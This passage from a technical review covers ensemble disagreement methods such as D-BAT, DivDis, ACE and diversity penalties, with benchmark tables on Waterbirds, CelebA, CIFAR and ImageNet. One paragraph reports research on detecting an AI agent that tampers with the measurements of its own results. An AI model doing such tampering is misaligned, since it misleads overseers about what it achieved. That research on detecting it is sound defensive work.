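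The other three datasets were more realistic. Waterbirds contains images of waterbirds and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds, and 95% of the training birds are on the matching background. Office-Home contains images of 65 kinds of household and office objects. Models were trained on its product images and clip art, then tested on real-world photographs. Camelyon17 contains tissue images, some of which show a tumour, and its test images come from a hospital not in the training data.

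The table gives test accuracy in percent when the unlabelled images resembled the test images.

| Dataset | Plain, one member | D-BAT, better member | Plain, average of two | D-BAT, average of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3 | 90.2 | – | – |
| Digit above clothing | 52.9 | 94.8 | – | – |
| Digit above photograph | 50.0 | 73.3 | – | – |
| Waterbirds | 86.0 | 88.7 | 85.8 | 87.5 |
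| Office-Home | 50.4 | 51.1 | 52.0 | 52.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3 | 93.1 | 80.9 | 91.9 |

The gains on the artificial datasets were very large, but they required both disagreement training and labelled validation images. Disagreement training produced a member that used the harder feature, which the plain networks evidently ignored, since their accuracy was near chance. Pagliardini and colleagues then identified that member using labelled validation images in which the easy feature was random, as it was in the test images. Someone without such images would have no way to choose between the member that used colour and the one that used shape. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of the two members' average on these datasets. When two members confidently disagree, their average is close to a tie, so it is useful for flagging unreliable predictions but poor for choosing a label.

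Choosing a member explains little of the gain on Camelyon17, because averaging the two D-BAT members gave 91.9% accuracy, 11 points more than averaging two plain networks. Pagliardini and colleagues still used labelled validation images to set the penalty weight. The best of the six weights they tried was the smallest, 0.000001. They explain that a strong penalty would harm the second member if the first already generalizes well. But it is puzzling that such a small penalty could raise accuracy so much, and the accuracies alone don't show whether the members came to disagree.

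On Office-Home, the better member improved by 0.7 points, which is within the variation between runs. The gain may be this small because the dataset has no single spurious feature for another member to avoid.

The method also worked with unlabelled images that differed from the test images, though usually less well. On Camelyon17, accuracy was 88.8% with unlabelled images from a different hospital. For the digits, Pagliardini and colleagues trained only on 0 to 4 and used randomly coloured digits 5 to 9 as the unlabelled set. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 90.1%. But when the photographs in the unlabelled set showed animals and other things instead of cars and trucks, accuracy on the paired images reached only 58.0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

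### Confidence on unfamiliar images

If D-BAT's disagreement extends beyond the unlabelled set, it should also make an ensemble less confident on unfamiliar images. Pagliardini and colleagues tested this by training pairs of small networks to tell zeros from ones, with the digits 2 to 9 as the unlabelled set. They blended a zero and a one in varying proportions, including some below 0 or above 1, such as twice the one minus the zero. Plain ensembles were uncertain only about blends near the boundary between the two digits, while D-BAT ensembles were also uncertain about blends far from it. Both kinds had about 99% accuracy on ordinary digits.

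However, the D-BAT ensembles' uncertainty about the distant blends varied widely across the 20 random seeds, even though all the ensembles had seen the same kind of data. Pagliardini and colleagues explain that training did not target these blends, and that members can differ in many ways. Such wide variation would be expected if part of the induced disagreement were arbitrary.

A harder test used four-member ensembles trained on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with the other five as the unlabelled set. On unfamiliar photographs from CIFAR-100, plain ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout often gave one class a probability above 0.9, while most of D-BAT's top probabilities were below 0.7. Accuracy on the familiar classes was 91.2% with D-BAT and 92% with the plain ensemble. D-BAT's lower confidence on unfamiliar photographs is an improvement, but without the matching figures for familiar photographs,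 we can't tell how well confidence separates the two groups.

Researchers have since adapted the idea to cases with no separate unlabelled set, as in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) and *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026). The second paper concerns satellite and aerial images. Its training procedure blurs each image with a probability of 0.3, then trains the heads to label the clear images correctly and give different answers to the blurred ones.

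### DivDis on birds, faces and chest X-rays

Lee and colleagues made Waterbirds harder by removing every training image in which the bird and background didn't match, so the background predicted the label perfectly. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is a model's lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird and background. All the ensembles had two members or heads.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
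|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 34.8% |
| Plain ensemble, better member chosen with labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis, better head chosen with labels | 82.4% |

These results are the clearest evidence of where the gain comes from. Using labels to choose a member added only 1.2 points to the plain ensemble, because both members relied on the background. Disagreement training accounts for nearly all of the remaining gain, although someone still has to pick the right head to benefit from it. The term for label proportions also helped, since DivDis reached only 77.5% without it.

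Lee and colleagues found that DivDis did better using 4 labelled images from the target data to choose a member than two alternatives did using 128 for training. One alternative added the images to the training set, and the other used them to retrain the last layer of a network.

DivDis did much worse on the original version of CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognize hair colour and the spurious feature is gender. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, while the best competing method reached 81.1%. Some training images in the original version break the correlation between hair colour and gender, and the competing methods are designed to give these images more weight.

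Tuning the competitors also required knowing which images broke the correlation. When Lee and colleagues instead tuned every method for average accuracy, DivDis stayed at 55.0% and the best competitor fell to 40.6%. DivDis had the highest worst-group accuracy on three of four other CelebA tasks with a perfect correlation in training. On the fourth, where the label was wavy hair and the spurious feature was high cheekbones, it scored 67.1%, while a plain network scored 71.9%.

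DivDis improved results only modestly on the chest X-rays, where the drain is the spurious feature. For patients with a collapsed lung but no drain, the AUROC was 0.737, compared with 0.717 for a plain network. For patients with a drain, it was 0.902, compared with 0.904. Lee and colleagues sampled the unlabelled set to contain equal numbers of images with and without drains, which requires knowing about the drains beforehand.

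Separating more than two competing features is harder still. Lee and colleagues built images from four small pictures, each of which predicted the training label perfectly. With four heads, the best head for each picture was 99.4% accurate on the handwritten digits, 75.1% on the house numbers, 66.1% on the clothing and 53.4% on the photographs, where guessing gives 50%. A network trained to use only the photographs reached 68.7%.

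### Disagreeing only where members already differ

ACE, the method of Daniels and colleagues, requires less disagreement than either D-BAT or DivDis. It trains the heads jointly and finds the unlabelled inputs in each batch on which they already disagree most. It then trains them to disagree more confidently only on those inputs. The user must specify the smallest share of unlabelled inputs on which the right rules would differ.

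Daniels and colleagues also used ACE and DivDis to detect when an AI agent has tampered with the measurements of its own results. They trained language models on trusted examples with accurate measurements and used an untrusted set, in which about 10% of cases were fakes, as unlabelled data. One head was meant to track the measurements and the other to track what had really happened. On both datasets, ACE and DivDis separated real successes from fake ones better than two baseline methods, but a classifier trained to recognize cases in which measurements contradicted one another did best. Unlike ACE and DivDis, that classifier works only if the agent's tampering leaves such contradictions.

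A retest on the original Waterbirds data shows how sensitive these methods can be. The same label trained both heads or members.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 84.7% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 67.7% |
| ACE | 92.8% | 70.9% |

D-BAT scored far below the plain network, although Pagliardini and colleagues had found that it improved accuracy on the same dataset. Its average accuracy had a standard deviation of 19 points between runs. Daniels and colleagues suggest that the first member had learned a mixture of bird and background, which gave the second member no clean rule to contradict. In support of this, D-BAT's average accuracy rose to 89.6% when they trained one member on labels for the background instead of the bird.

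The penalty weight may be another reason. Daniels and colleagues used 0.15, which they had tuned without target labels on the version with a perfect correlation. Pagliardini and colleagues had tuned theirs on labelled validation images with an even mix of backgrounds, and their best weight was 0.0001.

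## What happens when the unlabelled inputs are badly chosen or missing?

D-BAT and DivDis need unlabelled inputs on which the spurious rule and the right rule give different answers. Learning the right rule must also be the easiest way for ensemble members to disagree on those inputs. Someone has to collect these inputs before anyone knows which feature is spurious, and a poor choice can make the disagreement useless.

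### Telling the two datasets apart

In the earlier two-camera example, D-BAT's second member satisfied its loss without using shape, by reversing the colour rule on images from the new camera. It could tell the two sets of images apart if, for example, the new camera left a dark border around each picture.

| Image | Border | First member (colour) | Second member, using shape | Second member, using colour and border |
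|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled red three | No | Three | Three | Three |
| Labelled green eight | No | Eight | Eight | Eight |
| Unlabelled green three | Yes | Eight | Three | Three |
| Unlabelled red eight | Yes | Three | Eight | Eight |
| New green three | No | Eight | Three | Eight |

The two possible second members give the same answers on every labelled and unlabelled image, so the training loss doesn't favour either. They differ on a new green three without a border. The member that uses the border classifies it as an eight, as the first member does, so the ensemble shows no disagreement that would signal the error.

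A border is easier to detect than a digit's shape, so simplicity bias favours using the border to tell the training and unlabelled images apart instead of learning shape. Without the border, a member could tell them apart only by noticing that colour and shape don't match, which requires learning shape anyway. This may be why D-BAT did so well on coloured digits.

DivDis has the same weakness. One head could use colour on every image, while the other used colour on images without a border and an unrelated property, such as stroke thickness, on images with a border. Their predictions on the unlabelled images would be independent, as the loss requires, but neither head would have learned to use shape.

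Large networks may be especially prone to this problem. Pagliardini and colleagues chose penalty weights ranging from 1 down to 0.000001, and found that ResNets needed smaller weights than small convolutional networks. Their explanation, which they did not test directly, is that a large network can more easily find a way to disagree on the unlabelled images without using different features on the labelled ones.

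### How often the spurious rule fails

The unlabelled set can contain the wrong mixture of images even if nothing reveals which dataset an image came from. Benoit and colleagues measured this with the spurious ratio, the share of unlabelled inputs on which the spurious rule gives the right answer. The ratio is 1 if the set looks like the training data, 0.5 if the spurious feature is uninformative, and 0 if the spurious rule is always wrong.

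They began with a task like the one Pagliardini and colleagues had used to compare the two losses. The inputs were points in a plane, with a horizontal boundary as the spurious rule and a vertical one as the right rule. They again fixed the first member to the spurious rule, but varied the ratio. To make the comparison fair, they used a version of DivDis that trains its members one after another, as D-BAT does.

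At a ratio of 0, D-BAT found the right rule and DivDis found a diagonal boundary, as in the earlier results. At 0.5, D-BAT learned the exact reverse of the spurious rule and misclassified the training data. DivDis's boundary was about 56 degrees from the horizontal at a ratio of 0.25 and reached the vertical, the correct boundary, only at 0.5.

The pattern held for images of a digit above a car or truck, where the digit was the spurious feature. D-BAT did best at a ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other ratios. Tuning the penalty weight separately for each ratio didn't remove the problem. Near a ratio of 1, both methods' accuracy fell to chance, as expected, because the unlabelled images no longer separated the two rules.

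The effect was much smaller on celebrity photographs, with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious feature. The table gives average test accuracy.

| Method | Ratio 0 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6% | 82.8% | 74.6% |
| DivDis, trained one member at a time | 84.8% | 86.1% | 73.2% |

Each method still did best at the predicted ratio, but choosing between 0 and 0.5 changed accuracy by less than two points. With no conflicting images, accuracy fell by at least ten points.

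Nobody can calculate the ratio without labels for the unlabelled set or knowledge of which feature is spurious. Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating it and mixing the two losses accordingly, or collecting data with a suitable ratio. Both require some of the knowledge these methods were meant to replace.

### The choice of network

Benoit and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the network and its pretraining, the earlier training that gives a network its initial features. All the pretrained networks in the table learned from ImageNet, some with labels and some without. The Waterbirds percentages are worst-group accuracies on the version in which background predicts the label perfectly, and the Office-Home percentages are average accuracies.

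| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds, plain | Waterbirds, D-BAT | Waterbirds, DivDis | Office-Home, plain | Office-Home, D-BAT | Office-Home, DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 10.4 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-50, with labels | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 55.9 |
| Vision Transformer, with labels | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 | 75.9 | 79.2 | 70.7 |
| Vision Transformer, no labels (MAE) | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 47.9 |
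| Vision Transformer, no labels (DINO) | 9.2 | 47.6 | 11.2 | 55.5 | 61.6 | 10.3 |

Disagreement training helped a great deal on Waterbirds, but only with suitable pretraining. Replacing the ResNet with a transformer pretrained on the same labelled images cut DivDis's accuracy on Waterbirds from 70.5% to 22.7%, but raised it on Office-Home from 55.9% to 70.7%. The MAE transformer had the best ImageNet accuracy but was not the best choice on either dataset. On Office-Home, the choice of network affected accuracy far more than the added disagreement did, and DivDis did worse than the plain network in every comparison.

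The best network can also depend on the unlabelled set. Benoit and colleagues split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and built two spurious rules, one that a plain feedforward network tends to learn and one that a ResNet-18 tends to learn. Both rules matched the true labels throughout the training set. In one unlabelled set, the feedforward network's rule was always wrong and the ResNet's was right half the time. In the other, the ResNet's rule was always wrong and the feedforward network's was right half the time.

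With D-BAT, the feedforward network reached 89.2% on the first kind of data and 55.4% on the second, while the ResNet reached 56.7% and 77.0%. Each network did well only when the unlabelled images contradicted the spurious rule it had learned. The example is artificial, but it shows that the training data alone isn't enough to choose a good unlabelled set, because the right choice also depends on what the first member will learn.

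### Why more members did not help

Training more members, so that one might eventually find the right rule, brought little or no improvement when Benoit and colleagues tried up to five with each dataset's second-best network. D-BAT's best member on Waterbirds stayed at 57.1%, and its third, fourth and fifth members all scored about 45%. On Office-Home, D-BAT's best result rose only from 61.9% to 62.6%, while DivDis's fell from 55.9% to 53.1%. With up to 64 heads, DivDis got worse on Waterbirds. Preliminary checks suggested that averaging the disagreement loss over so many pairs made it hard to optimize.

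There is a mathematical reason not to expect much from numbers alone. Suppose the unlabelled set has four images, all threes, and seven members label them as follows, with T for three and E for eight:

TTEE, TETE, TEET, EETT, ETET, ETTE, EEEE

Any two members agree on at most half of the images, so the ensemble is very diverse, but no member is right on more than half. Benoit and colleagues extend the example with a construction from error-correcting codes. With 1,024 images, the construction allows 2,047 members that differ this much, none of them better than guessing.

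Disagreement training can succeed with two members because networks are strongly biased towards some rules over others. To measure this bias, Benoit and colleagues trained two new networks on the same labels from different starts and checked how often they agreed on new images. On a CIFAR-10 task, agreement was 0.83 for the true labels and 0.63 when the labels outside the training set were random. It was 0.82 and 0.81 for the rules that D-BAT and DivDis had found, so the induced disagreement reflected rules that networks learn consistently rather than random noise. However, those rules were only 60.1% and 57.3% accurate, where guessing gives 50%.

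### When the unlabelled set is a mixture

A hospital may be able to collect plenty of unlabelled X-rays in which most patients have known diseases and a few have a new one. Training members to disagree on all of them would produce false alarms on the familiar cases. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, propose a way to limit the disagreement to the unfamiliar cases, without knowing which they are:

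1. Train one classifier on the labelled data.
2. For each member, pick a different label and attach it to every unlabelled input.
3. Start the member from the trained classifier and continue training on the labelled data plus the artificially labelled inputs.
4. Stop when accuracy on held-out familiar data is at its highest.
5. For a new input, average the distance between each pair of members' predicted probabilities, and flag the input if the result is above a threshold.

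The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If one member gives 0.9 to "three" and 0.1 to "eight", and another gives the reverse, the distance is 0.8.

Early stopping is essential. Suppose the classifier has been trained to recognise threes and eights, and the unlabelled set also contains sevens. One ensemble member is trained with every unlabelled image labelled "three", and the other with every unlabelled image labelled "eight".

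| Unlabelled image | Member told "three", stopped early | Member told "eight", stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Three | Three |
| Eight | Eight | Eight |
| Seven | Three | Eight |

A network learns an eight labelled "three" late, like other mislabelled examples, because it conflicts with all the correctly labelled eights. There are no correctly labelled sevens to conflict with the artificial labels on sevens, so the network learns those early. If training continued too long, the members would also disagree on familiar digits. Țifrea and colleagues prove that a good stopping time exists for a two-layer network when the data form well-separated clusters of similar size. In practice, they use held-out accuracy to decide when to stop, because it starts to fall once a member learns the wrong labels.

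The main tests used unlabelled sets in which half of the images were unfamiliar. The table gives the AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar classes within the same collection. For comparison, it includes a single classifier, also trained with early stopping, that tells the labelled set from the unlabelled one.

| Collection | Plain ensemble, five members | Labelled-or-unlabelled classifier | Regularized disagreement, three members |
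|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

One competing method did slightly better on the house numbers, at 0.96, but it required knowing the true share of unfamiliar images. On a set of medical benchmarks, regularized disagreement had an average AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the best competitor. The extra training took around five minutes on two graphics processors.

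Regularized disagreement still raises many false alarms. With a threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar CIFAR-10 images, it wrongly flags 43% of familiar images, compared with 61% for the plain ensemble. It also can't be used until a batch of unlabelled data is available, and that batch must contain at least some examples of the new class.

This method only needs members to distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones, so telling datasets apart is no longer a failure. Whether a member labels an unfamiliar image "three" or "eight" depends on an arbitrary label from step 2, so the only useful information is which images the members disagree on. The method therefore can't supply the better rule that D-BAT and DivDis are designed to find.

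### Disagreeing on hard training images

If there is no unlabelled set at all, one option is to use some of the training data instead. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* adapts D-BAT's loss so that members disagree mainly on training images that the ensemble finds hard. Each image gets a weight equal to

(ensemble's loss on the image) / (average loss in its batch)²

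Suppose a batch has three easy images with a loss of 0.1 each and a hard one with a loss of 1.7. The average loss is 0.5, so the disagreement weights are 0.4 for each easy image and 6.8 for the hard one. Early in training, when all the losses might be four times as high, the weights would be only 0.1 and 1.7. This keeps the disagreement weak until the ensemble is good enough for its losses to identify the hard images.

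The method also saves computation by comparing only one random pair of members per batch. For five members, this cut the time per pass through the data from 585 seconds to 53. The members share an image transformer that is frozen except for its last two layers. Training only those layers made it possible to use all 1.28 million ImageNet training images.

Averaging five members gave 43.0% accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen to fool standard networks. Five separately trained members with varied training settings scored 39.9%, and D-BAT scored 37.8%. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of familiar objects, the accuracies were 48.7%, 46.5% and 45.2%, respectively.

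D-BAT may have done poorly because it barely diversified the ensemble. On slightly corrupted images, its five members gave an average of only 1.04 different answers per image. Replacing ImageNet-R with ImageNet-A as its unlabelled set made almost no difference to its accuracy. This doesn't contradict Benoit and colleagues, because the choice of inputs can't matter much if the members hardly disagree on them.

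The paper's score for detecting unfamiliar images is the sum, over all classes, of the highest probability that any member gives to that class. If every member is certain, the score equals the number of different answers. The table compares this score with the confidence of the averaged prediction from an ensemble whose members were trained separately with varied settings.

| Test images | Separate members, AUROC | Hard-image disagreement, AUROC | Accuracy of the disagreeing ensemble on ordinary images |
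|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly corrupted | 0.642 | 0.681 | 1.0% |
| Strongly corrupted | 0.861 | 0.894 | 1.0% |
| Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 0.969 | 0.977 | 82.9% |
| Other objects (OpenImages) | 0.923 | 0.941 | 82.9% |

The separately trained ensemble had 85.5% accuracy on ordinary images. The best settings for detecting corruption made the ensemble useless as a classifier, since its five members gave five different answers to nearly every ordinary image. It could still rank corrupted images slightly higher, because the score averaged 3.98 on ordinary images, 4.16 on slightly corrupted ones and 4.46 on strongly corrupted ones. The best settings for detecting unfamiliar objects lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points.

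Detection also depended on using a score designed to pick up the induced disagreement. In a separate comparison on ensembles trained this way, mutual information, the usual measure of disagreement, had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.59 on the four tests, little better than guessing.

Hard training images can reveal a spurious feature only if that feature sometimes fails to predict the label in the training data. On the original Waterbirds data, where 5% of training birds have a mismatched background, averaging four members gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.6%, against 78.3% for both D-BAT and DivDis and 72.0% for a plain ensemble. DivDis had the best single member, at 87.2% against 83.5%. Among the red threes and green eights, colour always predicts the digit, so no image is hard in a way that would reveal shape as another usable feature.

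*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* blurs the training images, which avoids this restriction and needs no extra data collection. However, blur is easy to detect, so heads could learn to disagree whenever an image is blurred and agree on every sharp one. Blurring also leaves a red three red, so it doesn't create the conflict between colour and shape that would reveal the spurious rule.

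### Sampling the whole input space

Another approach is to make members differ everywhere the training data don't prevent it. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, draw random inputs from the whole range of possible inputs and train the members with

loss = average misfit to the labels − γ × average variance of the members' predictions at the random inputs

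where γ sets the strength of the disagreement. They scale the answers to a bounded range, since otherwise the members could reduce the loss without limit by making ever more extreme predictions.

Jain and colleagues draw the inputs uniformly because nobody knows where unfamiliar inputs will come from. They prove that the uniform distribution has the smallest worst-case mismatch with the inputs that turn up, measured by KL divergence. With N possible inputs, it gives each a probability of 1/N. Any other distribution gives some input a lower probability, and would be a worse match if exactly that input turned up.

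In a one-dimensional example with gaps in the data, an ordinary ensemble was overconfident on one side of the data even with 120 members. An ensemble of four trained with γ = 3 was uncertain where data were missing and confident near the training points. With γ = 10, it was uncertain almost everywhere. Jain and colleagues recommend the largest γ that doesn't worsen predictions on held-out familiar data. This rule protects accuracy, but we can't use familiar data to check whether the spread elsewhere is the right size.

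Jain and colleagues ran a larger test on how strongly 38 proteins bind to short stretches of DNA. There are only about 32,000 sequences of the length they used, so random sampling covers every possible input. They trained on 300 sequences and held out the 10% with the strongest binding as unfamiliar data. Their method lowered the average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, from 0.749 for a plain ensemble to 0.715, and improved it for 26 of the 38 proteins. Maximizing variance on the training inputs instead gave 0.733. In a simulated search for strongly binding sequences, the method also found better ones than a plain ensemble for 26 proteins.

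When the held-out sequences were instead those made up mostly of the bases G and C, the gain was much smaller, from −0.694 to −0.701, and results improved for only 20 proteins. Holding out the most extreme answers may favour the method, because a model trained without them is likely to predict too low, and any extra spread, even arbitrary spread, reduces the penalty for being confidently wrong.

Random sampling seems less suitable for photographs, because almost every random arrangement of pixels looks like static. Ensemble members could learn to disagree about static without changing their predictions for realistic images. Jain and colleagues nonetheless report a gain when predicting age from photographs of men. They held out the oldest 10%, and the negative log-likelihood on this group fell from 1.310 to 1.129, although results varied considerably between the 20 runs. Their network was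 small, and Țifrea and colleagues list the method among those that don't work with deep neural networks.

The random inputs add little computing time and mainly increase memory use. One variant moves each random input a step towards where the ensemble members agree most before measuring the variance. This can double the computing time. On nine standard regression datasets with the highest 5% of answers held out, this variant had the best average rank. The basic method beat a plain ensemble on six of the nine.

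### Making images to disagree on

Ideal inputs for the coloured digits would look realistic but break the link between colour and shape. Pagliardini and colleagues tried to construct inputs automatically by searching for a small change to each training point that makes two members disagree. This worked for points in a plane but not for images. Deep networks are so sensitive to tiny changes that the search can nearly always find an imperceptible one that makes the members disagree, even if they have learned the same features.

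*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a diffusion model to generate counterfactuals, which are images that combine features in ways the training data don't, such as a green three. This removes the need to collect a separate set of images, but it requires a generator that can produce green threes even if every three in its training data is red. If the generator learns the link between colour and shape too closely, its images will have a spurious ratio close to 1, and Benoit and colleagues found that both D-BAT and DivDis fail at such ratios.

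## Does forced diversity make the members less accurate?

Members that give different answers to the same question can't all be right, so training them to disagree can reduce accuracy. How much it does depends on whether their errors cancel in the average and on which inputs they disagree about. A method can also make an ensemble more accurate while making its spread less useful as a warning, or do the reverse.

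### When errors cancel

For numerical predictions, an exact identity links the two quantities:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − spread

where the spread is the variance of the members' predictions. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, credit it to Krogh and Vedelsby's work of 1994. Suppose the true value is 0 and there are two members:

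| Predictions | Average member error | Spread | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Suppose two members both predict 1 when the correct value is 0. Moving the second member's prediction to −1 leaves its squared error at 1 and makes the average exactly right. Moving it to 3 adds the same spread, but raises its squared error to 9 and makes the average worse. Extra spread helps only if the members' average squared error rises by less than the spread does. For errors of a given size, averaging two members helps most when their errors have opposite signs and cancel.

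A similar decomposition exists for classification. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that more diversity is certain to help only if bias and variance stay fixed, and that methods for adding diversity often change them.

Errors also have less room to cancel in classification, because no probability can exceed 1. If two members both give the right label a probability of 0.99, the loss of their average (−ln of the averaged probability) is 0.01. If one of them drops to 0.5, the average falls to 0.745 and the loss rises to 0.29, and the other member, already at 0.99, has almost no room to compensate.

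Diversity's good reputation comes from weaker models. In a random forest, each decision tree trains on a resample of the data and uses only some of the features. This makes the individual trees less accurate, but their mistakes overlap less. If three classifiers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. A strong network already classifies most inputs correctly and confidently, and on those inputs, making the members disagree more can only lower their confidence or add wrong answers.

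### Nearly 600 ensembles

*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) tested this difference on 574 ensembles of image classifiers. Most had four members, but those trained on ImageNet had three. The small networks were LeNet and an eight-layer ResNet, and the large ones included an 18-layer ResNet and a DenseNet with over 100 layers.

They added one of four diversity measures to the training loss, with an adjustable weight that could either encourage diversity or discourage it:

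- the variance of the probabilities that members give to the right label
- the divergence between each member's prediction and the average of the others
- mutual information, the usual disagreement score
- the members' average loss minus the loss of their average prediction

| Intervention | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging diversity | Helped 73% of 86 ensembles | Harmed 61% of 134 and made no significant difference to 29% |
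| Discouraging diversity | Harmed 56% of 82, made no difference to 40% and helped 4% | Left 74% of 149 as good as before or better |

Some of the large ensembles trained for diversity did worse than a single network. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 71.5% with ordinary training to 71.1% when training moderately encouraged diversity and 70.2% when it strongly encouraged diversity. Mildly discouraging diversity gave 71.4%. Results on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for the CIFAR-10 classes, followed the same pattern as those on the original test images.

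Abe and colleagues examined the test images on which members disagreed most after diversity training. An ordinary ensemble would have classified most of these images correctly. The same was true for small networks, but they make more errors and less confident predictions, so averaging can help them more.

If bounded probabilities cause the harm, it should disappear when predictions have no upper limit, as in regression. Abe and colleagues confirmed that large regression ensembles can benefit from added diversity. Added diversity also did less harm to classifiers trained with label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence. It is less clear why discouraging diversity sometimes helps. They suggest that it may reduce random variation between networks, as making the networks larger does, but they did not test this.

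Combining networks of different designs can also create diversity, without an explicit penalty. Abe and colleagues formed 1,050 such mixed ensembles for CIFAR-10 and 427 for ImageNet, each from four networks of similar quality. When their members were equally good, mixed ensembles did slightly better than ensembles of one design. But even on shifted test images, the best ensembles overall had the strongest members and very little diversity, so improving the members helps accuracy more than making them more varied.

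The study covers only diversity in predictions, not repulsion between weights, features or gradients. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) still describes the benefit of explicit diversity methods for large models as debated.

### Members that offset one another

Joint training adjusts all the members together to minimize the error of their average prediction, which is the error an ensemble's users care about. By the identity, this error equals the members' average error minus their spread. Jeffares and colleagues found that joint training did worse than separate training for all eight network designs they tried on ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 68.1% with separate training to 62.7% with joint training for five 18-layer ResNets, and from 56.3% to 42.7% for five SqueezeNets, a much smaller design.

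They blame what they call learner collusion. Suppose two members both predict 2. If one moves to 12 and the other to −8, their average is still 2, while the spread rises from 0 to 100. The average member error also rises by 100, so the joint loss doesn't change and training does nothing to prevent the shift. If the loss gave the spread any more weight, the members could lower the loss without limit by moving further apart. Jeffares and colleagues prove that the same problem affects a wide class of losses, including the usual one for classification.

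They looked for three signs of collusion on four regression datasets, gradually shifting from separate to joint training:

1. The spread stayed low for most of the range, then grew sharply near fully joint training, often far beyond the ensemble's squared error.
2. Subtracting each member's constant offset, which leaves the average prediction unchanged, typically removed about half of the spread in jointly trained ensembles.
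3. Removing a few members at random did much more damage after joint training, since the remaining members' offsets no longer cancelled.

A constant offset doesn't help detect unfamiliar inputs, because it adds the same disagreement to every input. Collusion also harmed accuracy on new data. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the gap between training and test loss was much larger with joint training than with separate training.

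More recent papers report similar problems. In *Virtual neural networks* (2026), adding a diversity term to the loss of an ensemble whose members train simultaneously left the ensemble's accuracy at chance. In *NeuroTrails* (2025), where the members are heads on a shared network, giving the heads a larger part of the network made them disagree more, but beyond a certain point performance got worse.

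### Disagreeing only outside the labelled data

Abe et al. and Jeffares et al. rewarded diversity on labelled training inputs, where every member should give the same answer. Defenders of induced disagreement can reply that members should disagree on other inputs, such as images that show none of the known classes. No label is right for these images, so the members lose no accuracy by disagreeing.

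The reply is weaker for unfamiliar inputs that do have a right answer. If two members always contradict each other on green threes, their average accuracy on those images can't exceed 50%. D-BAT and DivDis accept this limit because a user can later choose the better member. Deep anti-regularized ensembles give up accuracy away from the training data altogether. According to *probly* (2026), the method makes the weights as large as possible while the members still fit the training data, so that performance collapses on unfamiliar inputs and those inputs can be detected.

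Making members disagree away from the training data has mostly preserved accuracy on familiar inputs. On a mixture of clear and ambiguous digits, Steger and colleagues got 83.5% accuracy both without repulsion and with repulsion on eMNIST characters, and 83.2% with repulsion on the training images. In the ImageNet experiments of *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, using D-BAT to make members disagree on unlabelled drawings and other renditions lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 0.3 percentage points. D-BAT's AUROC for detecting unfamiliar objects was 0.939, compared with 0.923 for the best separately trained ensemble.

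### Random labels for unlabelled images

Pitas and Arbel (2023), in *Something for (Almost) Nothing*, use unlabelled data to improve calibration, with a much simpler procedure than D-BAT's:

1. For each unlabelled image, draw as many different labels at random as there are members.
2. Give each member one of these labels.
3. Train each member separately on the labelled images with their true labels and the unlabelled images with its assigned labels, which count for less or more depending on a chosen weight.

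With ten classes and ten members, exactly one member is assigned the right label for each unlabelled image, though nobody knows which one. If all the members fit their labels perfectly, one gives the right label a probability of 1 and the other nine give it 0, so the variance of these probabilities is 0.09 whatever the right label is.

Pitas and Arbel prove an upper bound on the ensemble's expected loss that falls as this variance rises. But the bound rises with the members' training loss and the size of their weights. Memorizing random labels may require large weights, so the theory doesn't guarantee a net benefit.

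They tested ten-member ensembles with 1,000 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images:

| Network | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, random labels | Calibration error, plain | Calibration error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 52.2% | 51.4% | 0.184 | 0.131 |
| Feedforward network | 39.8% | 40.1% | 0.238 | 0.098 |
| Wide ResNet | 52.9% | 52.6% | 0.096 | 0.010 |

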